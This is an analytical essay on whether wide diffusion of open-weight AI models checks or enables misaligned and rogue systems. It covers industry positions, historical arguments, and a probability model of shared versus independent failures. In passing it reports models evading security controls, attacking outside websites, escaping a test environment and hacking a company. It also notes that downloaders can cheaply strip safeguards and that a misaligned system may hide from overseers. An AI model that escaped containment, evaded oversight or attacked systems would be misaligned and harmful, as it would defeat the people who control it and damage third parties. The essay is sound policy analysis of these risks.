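# Spreading advanced AI among many actors: a check on misaligned systems or fuel for rogue AI

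## The question and the ways of spreading AI

A large AI model is essentially a very big file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the files of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers release models with *open weights*, which anyone can download, run and modify. By late 2026, companies in China, the United States and Europe were publishing capable models this way. People disagree about whether this raises or lowers the risk that an AI system will pursue aims nobody wanted and escape human control. Some think the best protection is to have many capable systems in many hands, because the sound ones can detect and resist a misaligned one. Others think publishing strong models gives a misaligned system the means to copy itself and allows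 a single fault to spread everywhere.

Both views surfaced around Meta's release of Muse Glimmer, a set of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, on 10 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay the same day against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies. According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, he found it "inherently problematic" to think that safety requires an "extreme concentration of power". On this view, releasing models openly is itself a safeguard. By November, Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* contrasts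 this remark with replies from supporters of open models.

Both men speak for companies with money at stake, but think tanks are divided too. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous and says government restriction is the greater risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that users can strip out a published model's protections with minimal effort and that nobody can recall the copies. Meta acts on both views. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the company announced a stronger model, Wonder, in October and kept it closed, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said security and performance are the reasons it generally does not open its most advanced technology.

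In much of this dispute, people are addressing different questions. Princen's remark came up in a discussion of cybersecurity, and Zuckerberg's concerned corporate power. Neither is quite a claim about AI systems that act on their own, and stating such a claim requires defining some terms.

### What a download contains

The weights of a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 consist of hundreds of billions of numbers and take up several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's newsletter explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the finished model. They usually don't have the training data or the training code, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source". Without these, someone looking for hidden faults can test the model for as long as they like, but can't inspect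 the training data or repeat the training to see where a fault came from.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it knows or how it behaves. It costs little compared with the original training. Someone who downloads a general model can adapt it to a specialised task in hours on one high-end graphics chip, using methods that adjust only a small set of parameters. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its larger model, Muse Spark. Copying, fine-tuning and distillation all produce descendants of an earlier model, and a base model and its descendants form a *lineage*.

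Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and put filters around it that screen its inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads the model can simply not run the filters. Removing the trained refusals takes some work, though not much. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removing them laborious.

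### Rogue systems and obedient ones

Developers train a model on examples and reward instead of writing out its aims line by line, so its aims may differ from the ones they intended. A *misaligned system* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A *rogue AI* is a misaligned system that acts outside any human's control. A model that quietly cheats on its tests while running on the company's servers is misaligned but not rogue, because its operator can still shut it down.

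A person who misuses an obedient model presents a different problem. In October 2026 researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report this alongside incidents from the summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. No one had asked for the summer attacks. Ding and Anderson also describe a milder episode, in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute but did not try to breach other companies' sites. It is arguable whether a model that escapes a test environment is fully rogue, since a developer that runs the model on its own machines can still stop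 it.

Misuse and rogue AI are separate problems, but they are easily confused because stripped safeguards feature in both. A hacker who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing makes it more obedient, at least to the hacker. Most of the evidence cited in the public debate concerns criminals using open weights. This is evidence about misuse, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions from it about rogue AI.

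Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, with changes that looked harmless and that standard tests often missed. If many people modify models, some models could therefore misbehave in ways nobody intended. Someone could also deliberately train a model to pursue a destructive goal and then let it run unsupervised. This doesn't fit the definition of rogue AI neatly, because somebody intended the goal, but it would pose about the same practical problem for everyone else.

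### Five kinds of diffusion

*Diffusion* is the spread of advanced AI among many developers, owners or users. The word covers at least five arrangements, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. "Frontier" developers in the table are those that train the most capable models of the day.

| Kind of diffusion | Does it add independently trained systems? | Who can withdraw access? | Who can remove the safeguards? |
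|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent frontier developers | Yes, at least one per developer | Each developer, for models whose weights it has kept | Each developer, for its own models |
| Published weights | One for each new base model, none for each download | Nobody | Anyone with a copy and modest skill |
| Wide access to hosted models | No | The provider | The provider; users can only try to get round them |
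| Early access for selected defenders | No | The provider | The provider, which may relax them for these users |
| Many copies of one model | No | Whoever runs the copies | Whoever holds the weights |

Having several frontier developers concerns who trains models, while the other four arrangements concern who can use a model once it exists and can be combined freely. DeepSeek trains its own models, publishes weights and runs a hosted service, so it contributes to diffusion in at least three ways. Under its December 2026 release policy, approval to offer a model through the website does not extend to publishing its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

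The biggest practical difference between hosted and open-weight models is that a developer can withdraw only the hosted ones. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. A website can stop offering a file, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies still work. Licences are a weak substitute for withdrawal. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

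With a hosted model, the provider can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. The column on safeguards slightly oversimplifies this. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the service, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments in breaking safeguards used this access. Advocates of open weights also complain that the power to withdraw a dangerous model is the same power that lets a provider cut off its customers. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service, every application that depended on them had to switch models or stop working, while organisations running downloaded models faced no such disruption.

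Giving defenders early access changes when actors get a capable system but not how many systems there are. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and made it available to selected organisations for defensive security work, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equally capable tools. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on which organisations are selected. Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open models, turned to open models for its defence when OpenAI's agents hacked it in July 2026. Philip Rathle of the software firm Neo4j attributes this to Hugging Face's lack of access to sufficiently capable frontier systems, while the Business Standard account attributes it to the limits that closed models place on cybersecurity work.

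A provider with millions of customers can run many copies of one model from a single file without publishing the weights, and it can patch or stop all of them together. Once the weights are public, each owner decides alone whether to patch or stop their copy. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, an intermediate course in which a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and only then publishes the weights. The developer learns more before publishing but still can't undo publication afterward.

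### One model with a million owners

Suppose a million people download the same open-weight model and run it at home or at work. Each person controls a copy and gives it their own instructions, and no company can switch off all the copies. But this adds only one separately trained model to those in use, or none if the model was already in use somewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that training has a one-in-ten chance of leaving a hidden fault that makes a model misaligned. If one model is trained and copied a million times, there is a 90% chance that none of the copies has the fault and a 10% chance that all of them do. If a million groups each train a model from scratch, independently and with the same odds, almost certainly about 100,000 of the models will have a fault and about 900,000 will not. The expected number of faulty systems is 100,000 in both cases. But separate training makes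 it almost certain that there will be some faulty models and many sound ones to set against them, whereas copying leaves a 10% chance that there will be no sound models.

This bears on the *balance-of-power argument*, the claim that many capable AI systems with different owners and aims will keep any bad one in check. Publishing a model gives it many owners. If the model is obedient, its copies will also have many different aims, because each copy takes its aims from whoever runs it. But a misaligned model pursues an aim that came out of its training, and every copy had the same training, so the copies' aims may be much less varied.

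The example of a million owners running copies of one model simplifies in at least two respects. First, a shared fault might appear only in certain circumstances, and the owners will use their copies in very different ones, so the copies may not all misbehave at once. Second, owners modify what they download. Hugging Face listed more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, counting each fine-tuned variant separately, but it isn't clear how independent these variants are. Casper and colleagues observe that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the main phase of training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. If aims behave like knowledge in this respect, a few hours of fine-tuning would leave an inherited fault largely in place, but that assumption needs evidence.

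The owners do add scrutiny, which has nothing to do with training. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, answered Princen's complaint by saying that people can fix flaws that everyone can see. He seems right about finding flaws, but fixing them is harder because a repaired version reaches only the owners who choose to install it. A careless or hostile owner's copy stays unrepaired.

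### Who publishes strong open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies led open-weight publishing for most of the year. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM models and DeepSeek's V4-Flash are also among the strongest. The phone maker Xiaomi publishes models as well. American firms released competing models in the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (News, 2026) reports that Wang called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. It runs on two linked Apple desktop computers, an indication of the hardware a strong model now requires. Nvidia and a younger company, Reflection, released open models for business use (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*). In Europe, the French company Mistral released Large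 4, which has a trillion parameters. Google and OpenAI also publish open-weight families, Gemma and gpt-oss, but keep their stronger models closed. There are therefore roughly a dozen publishers and perhaps a dozen lineages of strong models, or fewer if some were trained on others' outputs.

Price drives much of the demand. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives planned to use more of the cheaper open models over the next year. AI is spreading on this scale for commercial reasons, whatever the effect on safety, and few of these buyers are likely to have had rogue AI in mind.

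However, publishers have begun to hold back on their top models. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without weights and promised smaller open versions. One of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, was out by 4 December. Tencent and Moonshot cut back the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The Chinese government is sending mixed signals. Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing and, in the same speech, for "security and controllability". Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* cites this pairing as a reason to doubt that Beijing has settled on openness. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure,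 government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Such limits would probably affect open-weight models most, because anyone overseas can download them.

DeepSeek's December policy goes furthest in putting the new caution into writing. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model is less capable in an area than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish it. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. For models at the global frontier, DeepSeek will not publish weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety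 margin. It will also test candidates for open release with its hosted service's protections switched off, since downloaders would run them that way. The policy does not commit DeepSeek to withholding any particular model. As TechNode describes it, each stronger open release, whether by DeepSeek or by a rival with no such policy, also raises the level below which the next model needs no special approval.

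## The argument that good AI will check bad AI, 2015 to 2026

The balance-of-power argument dates back to OpenAI's founding in December 2015. When OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company, its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both give this wording, but the version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely". The founders said they would encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents, but they did not mention model weights.

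OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that Scott Alexander quoted in his Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having few. Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

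Altman was describing two dangers at once, a misaligned machine that goes off the rails and an obedient one that serves Dr. Evil. His reason for optimism, that most humans are good, helps only with the second, because it concerns what the owners of AI systems will ask for and not whether the systems will do it. Musk also moved between the two dangers. Carmichael, in *Elon Musk*, reports that Musk told the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2016 that the "democratization of A.I. technology" would leave an "evil dictator A.I." powerless.

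### The first replies

Alexander replied six days after the announcement. He thought both men had asked who would use a superhuman AI and skipped the harder question of whether anyone could control it. He wrote that even a Dr. Evil with usable control over the first superintelligence would be a better outcome than we had a right to expect. He worried instead about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but is in a hurry. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because he skips the tests that Dr. Good takes time to run. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would side with Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good's team publishes its results, he argued, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so openness lets the least careful developer decide when it is first used.

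The reply depends on two assumptions. The first is a *hard takeoff*, a jump from roughly animal-level AI to something far beyond humans in weeks or months. Alexander argued for it from evolution. Getting from cows to hominids with spears took twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands, so the differences in intelligence that matter in practice may fall within a narrow band. The second is that AI would be hard to control, because an AI with a mistaken goal would have no reason to accept a correction. OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly. Alexander granted that there would then probably be many about equally advanced systems, which people could adjust until the systems cooperated.

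In a message that Willison (2024) reproduced, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) also brought up the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need, but while defending openness against Alexander.

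In August 2026, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* what he and other critics had got wrong. They "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet" and had expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with a copy could be their own frontier laboratory. Hardware turned out to matter a great deal, and he writes that people who download a model can use it but not improve upon it. This is slightly too strong, since people do fine-tune the models they download, but Dr. Amoral would need to train a stronger successor. Alexander is now neutral on open weights. However, his correction addresses the race but not the control problem, and he says in the same post that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

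Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness from the start. The most thorough early treatment is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the journal *Global Policy* accepted for publication in 2017. Bostrom distinguished the *control problem*, how to design AI that does what its designers intend, from the *political problem*, how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. He quoted Musk calling wide access "the best defense against the misuse of AI" and classed this under the political problem. He then considered separately whether having many AIs would help with the control problem.

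The idea, as Bostrom stated it, is that close competition makes it less likely that one system gets a decisive lead. There would be many systems of comparable ability, built by different people for different purposes. If the controls on one of them failed, the others, "presumably under human control", would hem it in. Bostrom found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness:

- The existence of many AIs does not guarantee that any of them act in human interests. Competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.
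- If the AIs are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same control flaw. Open development could make this more likely, because laboratories would reuse each other's code instead of inventing their own.
- Even simple trading algorithms have interacted to produce a stock-market crash that nobody planned, and AIs capable of strategy might find new ways to fail together.
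- A balance may not last. One AI, or a coalition of them, might make a technological breakthrough that ends it.

Bostrom also described how the argument could work if one assumes that AIs of the same design still check each other as long as they have different goals. Different developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer would have little reason to, since an AI with other goals would not be working purely for that developer. The AIs would then compete for human customers much as companies do. Bostrom did not endorse these assumptions. He thought the effect of multiplicity on control was unclear on balance, and gave more weight to a drawback of close competition. If a control method takes six more months to build and test once the AI itself works, a developer with rivals close behind may lose the lead by waiting.

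### Meta takes up the argument

By 2024 the best-known advocates of the argument were at Meta, which was publishing the weights of its Llama models. That January, TIME asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, about people who would misuse open models. He said it was better to open the technology as widely as possible than to keep it secret, because progress would then be fast and the bad guys would always trail behind. "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI," he said.

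Later in the interview, LeCun used the phrase again in answer to a question about existential risk. After he said that AI systems would be subservient because people set their goals, his interviewer, Billy Perrigo, asked what would happen if a human with an urge to dominate programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun replied that if an AI behaved badly, "either by bad design or deliberately", there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as society has police and armies. The words "by bad design" extend the claim from criminals to misaligned systems, but LeCun gave no further reason to think it held for them.

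Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. Perrigo later reprinted the exchange in his newsletter. He described himself as agnostic about existential risk and said he had wanted to scrutinize LeCun's position.

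The reply does not really meet the objection. Police usually prevail because they outnumber and outgun any one criminal and have the backing of courts and governments. If everyone has the same model, the police still outnumber the criminal but are no longer better armed. LeCun's argument also requires the good AIs to be "smarter", but open release by itself gives good and bad actors the same model. Good actors would need another advantage, perhaps more computing power or stronger models that they kept closed.

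LeCun may have thought this hardly mattered, because he expected progress to be gradual. He called it preposterous to imagine that someone would turn on a gigantic computer and lose control of the world a minute later. On social media he said that people worried about AI risk only because of the myth of a hard takeoff. Wright (2024), in *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, answered that many critics of open models feared engineered pathogens, financial sabotage or carelessness, none of which requires a takeoff. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

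Mark Zuckerberg was more careful on this point in his open letter of July 2024, which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. According to a summary in the newsletter Transformer, he argued that open models would reduce unintended harm, including loss of control, because they are more transparent and many people can scrutinise them. He argued separately that misuse would be manageable because, if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. So he applied the balance-of-power argument only to human wrongdoers, and he assumed the balance would favour the authorities. Transformer objected that anyone can trivially undo the safety measures Meta builds in before release. This mainly weakens the argument about misuse, since scrutiny might still uncover unintended faults.

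### The July 2026 letter

The argument returned in the summer of 2026, while the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Palantir and the security firm CrowdStrike. Willison put the number of signatory companies at 235 by early August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not sign and published its own position on open weights.

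Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* connects the companies' positions with how they make money. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people run. Business interest explains Google's and OpenAI's signatures less well, since both companies mostly sell access to closed models.

Most of the letter is about competition, prices and customers' control over their own data, but two paragraphs deal with safety. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models "so they can detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". They add that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single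 points of failure.

The signatories come closest to discussing misaligned systems when they mention a model that fails undetected. Otherwise they write about attackers and security. Their remark about single points of failure could be extended to rogue AI, since if one model has a hidden fault, it would be good to have others without it. That argument depends on the models being independent of one another. But the signatories also defend distillation, calling it a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation, and distilled models may be less independent than the number of companies behind them suggests.

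### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg previewed his 2026 position in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, described in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta published the full version, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). The letter's signatories wrote mostly about the economy, but Zuckerberg proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The trade publication PPC Land counted the phrase "balance of power" 23 times.

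He would give every person a superintelligent agent and let the agents' owners check one another, as people and institutions with competing interests do in a democracy. He describes his opponents as wanting to take enough time to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks this is impossible because people's values conflict, so any single system would have to put some values above others and could not be benevolent to everyone.

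Two thought experiments support this. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to harden every system. The first example also relies on a judge, and the second assumes that the same tool helps defenders more than attackers. In both, the AI does exactly what its owner wants, so neither example covers an AI with plans of its own.

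Zuckerberg discusses misuse and existential risk in separate sections and describes a different balance of power in each. In the case of misuse, he wants defenders to be stronger than criminals and terrorists. He writes that defenders will have more computing power, so they will get more intelligence out of the same models, and that they will sometimes have better models too. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training so that it can find and fix weaknesses before release. In biology, he would rather control physical materials than knowledge.

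He wants something closer to equality as a protection against AI itself, with "no singular centralized superintelligence". As many people and businesses as possible should have different agents, aligned to their own goals, "that check and compete with each other in the ways our natural economy behaves". He thinks several frontier laboratories whose models have different values would improve the balance further, since the models could also check each other. He writes that, from this perspective, the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. His position is quite close to the set of assumptions that Bostrom put together ten years earlier, including the comparison with a market.

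Zuckerberg presents the agents as the main safeguard and the variety of laboratories as a further improvement. Against misaligned AI, the variety of laboratories probably matters more. A billion agents built on one Meta model could all have the same fault, whoever owns them, while laboratories that train their own models might make different mistakes.

Zuckerberg's argument also requires the agents to be aligned. He argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This inference seems hasty. Wide use would be evidence that the agents behave well in the situations their users see. Billions of users could still miss a fault that appeared only in rare circumstances, or only once the agents had much more control. Zuckerberg does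 acknowledge, in a passage on self-improving AI, that one system might in theory outgrow all the others combined.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that the essay redefines AI safety as distributing power instead of controlling the systems being built. That is a little unfair, because the essay has a section on maintaining control. But Zuckerberg does treat AI as one more party that might become too powerful, alongside companies and governments, and he prescribes the same remedy for all of them.

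### Why misuse and misalignment need separate arguments

The argument that good AI will check human misuse of AI is fairly strong. Its premises are that most people do not want to attack anyone and that AI systems do what their owners want. It follows that most AI capability will serve harmless purposes, and that the authorities can use their share of it against the few people who cause trouble. The authorities might not win, but what people are like gives some reason to think that most of the AI would be on their side or neutral.

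With misaligned AI, the second step is the doubtful one. If systems may not do what their owners want, the owners' good intentions are weak evidence of how the systems will behave. Any reason to expect most systems to be sound has to come from how developers train them. Defenders are also in a worse position. Police who use an obedient model against a hacker can rely on it, but if they face a misaligned system instead, they have to consider that their own model may have the same fault.

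In his 2026 post, Alexander also distinguishes criminal misuse of AI from a takeover by superintelligent AI by how much warning each would give. He thinks governments prepare badly for disasters but react strongly to them. He is therefore willing to wait on criminal misuse, because the first serious harm would probably be limited and would lead to a ban or something like it. He does not apply this reasoning to a takeover, because a clever adversary would avoid alarming anyone until it was ready, and there might be no small disaster to react to.

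The two arguments partly overlap. Better defences against hacking, for instance, would hinder both a human attacker and a rogue AI. A statement such as LeCun's therefore has some merit, but it applies a conclusion that is plausible for one danger to another without the extra premises it needs there.

### The six premises

Applied to misaligned AI, the balance-of-power argument needs all of the following:

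1. No system runs far ahead of the others.
2. Failures are independent enough that most AI resources stay with well-behaved systems.
3. Those systems notice bad ones and act against them.
4. Defence can succeed at similar capability.
5. Defenders can stop a bad system before it spreads beyond reach.
6. A balance among AI systems leaves people in control.

The first five premises are meant to show that no misaligned system gets its way for long, and the sixth is meant to show that this keeps people safe. Each premise is a matter of degree, and strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. For example, defenders with nine-tenths of the world's computing power can tolerate less favourable odds than defenders with a bare majority. Still, the argument fails at a different step depending on which premise is false.

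If one system runs far ahead, it could defeat all the others combined, so the outcome would depend on whether that system was aligned, however many others there were. An aligned leader might be a good thing. LeCun's "smarter, good AIs" would be leaders of this sort, and Alexander hopes that closed models, if aligned, could use a lead of about six months to warn people and prepare. But this protection depends on superior force, and anyone who advocates it has to explain why the strongest system will be one of the good ones.

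The premise about independence also assumes that failures are uncommon. If each model independently had a 60% chance of being misaligned, adding more models would only make a misaligned majority more likely. If failures are uncommon but shared, there may occasionally be no sound systems left to respond. Resources matter as well as numbers. If one company's model runs on 60% of the relevant hardware, a fault in that model is enough to put most AI resources on the wrong side, however many sound models share the rest.

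A majority of aligned AI systems could also do nothing about a misaligned one. Zuckerberg mentions that his agent plans baking recipes for his daughter and orders the ingredients. Such an agent may be perfectly aligned but lack both the information to recognise a rogue system and any instruction to look for one. A misaligned system may have reason to hide. If aligned systems do not notice it, or notice but do not act, only the people who happen to be watching are left to check it. Altman's statement that many AIs "will work to stop" bad actors depends on somebody having given them this job.

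Good AI systems that notice a bad one and act against it will achieve little if attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom imagined a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. In such a world, a few bad systems could do enormous damage even if equally capable good ones surrounded them. Adding more actors would make things worse, because any of them might produce the organism and the good ones could not offset the harm.

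Defenders might protect every important network while copies of a rogue system keep running on rented or stolen machines elsewhere. Unless defenders can remove those copies, they have to keep winning for as long as the copies last, and the other premises have to stay true for just as long. Removing the copies is a separate requirement from repelling an attack, and the letter's admission that nobody controls published weights is relevant to it.

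Finally, a balance among AI systems might hold without doing people much good. Corporations compete for customers under a state that can enforce the law against them. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, Bostrom doubted that a balance among them would last long or that humans would fare well. In his less attractive comparison, with seventeenth-century Europe, the AIs would be the strong states and human populations would be the small principalities, hoping to stay safe by joining the winning coalition.

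## Why the answer depends on whether failures are shared

The second premise, that failures are independent enough to leave most AI resources with well-behaved systems, is the easiest of the six to quantify. A small probability model shows how people who agree about the odds of misalignment can still disagree about diffusion. They may have different catastrophes in mind, or disagree about how similar AI systems are.

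### One failure or a majority

Suppose there are n equally powerful AI systems, each with probability p of being misaligned. Assume for now that failures are independent, so one system being misaligned doesn't make another more likely to be. The risk then depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe.

In the *one-is-enough case*, a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, whatever the others do. Bostrom's engineered microorganism would put the world in this case. People are safe only if all n systems are sound. If each is misaligned with probability p, the chance that all are sound is (1 − p)^n, and the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With illustrative values of p = 0.2 and n = 9, the chance that all nine are sound is 0.8^9, or about 0.13. The risk is therefore about 0.87, compared with 0.20 for a single system.

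In the *majority case*, catastrophe requires misaligned systems to hold more than half of AI resources. Because the nine systems are equally powerful, at least five must be misaligned. The chance that exactly k of n systems are misaligned is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k systems from n. There are 126 ways to choose five systems from nine, and the chance of exactly five failures is about 0.017. Six or more failures add about 0.003. The total is about 0.02, a tenth of the risk from a single system.

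The majority case is related to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem, as restated in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), is that if voters are each better than chance and vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the panel grows. The balance-of-power argument treats AI systems rather like these jurors. In the one-is-enough case there is effectively no vote, because one bad system can act alone.

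There has been a similar argument about guarding nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding security forces could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, partly because each extra guard might be working with the terrorists. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* accepts this but adds that a larger force is better able to contain a traitor, since it can post two people wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow this two-man rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-man rule. The number of failures needed to cause a catastrophe therefore depends partly on design, and similar rules might prevent a single failure from being enough to cause some AI catastrophes.

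Many dangers probably fall between the two cases. With nine independent systems and p = 0.2, the risk is 0.56 if two misaligned systems are enough to cause a catastrophe, 0.26 if it takes three and 0.09 if it takes four. A single system's risk is 0.2, so nine are safer only if a catastrophe takes at least four of them. If there were thousands of independent systems, almost exactly a fifth would be misaligned, and diffusion would protect people only against catastrophes that required more than a fifth of the total. For diffusion to help, the share of systems needed for a catastrophe must be comfortably larger than p, but it doesn't have to be a majority.

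### Adding a common cause

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several parts that were supposed to back each other up fail for the same reason. For AI systems, the common cause might be a training method that every developer uses, a shared body of data, or a base model that several others are built from.

The simplest way to add this to the model is to suppose that, with probability c, all the systems have a single fate. They are then all misaligned, with probability p, or all sound. With probability 1 − c they fail independently, as before. Each system's own chance of being misaligned is still p, and the overall risk is

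c × p + (1 − c) × (the risk if failures are independent).

For c = 0.5, the one-is-enough risk is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.87, or 0.53. The majority risk is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.11.

| Nine systems, p = 0.2 | One-is-enough case | Majority case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (c = 0) | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Partly shared failures (c = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Fully shared failures (c = 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
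| One system, for comparison | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If failures are independent, spreading AI among many actors reduces the risk when harm requires a majority of systems to fail, but increases it when one failure is enough. Both effects weaken when failures are partly shared and disappear when they are fully shared, because nine systems that always fail together are as risky as one. This is true of a million people running the same downloaded model, unless their modifications change the model's goals.

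When one failed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is lower if failures are shared. Someone who mainly fears an engineered plague therefore has some reason to prefer that everybody use copies of one model, ideally a very well tested one. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, though it is uncomfortable for anyone who dislikes monopolies.

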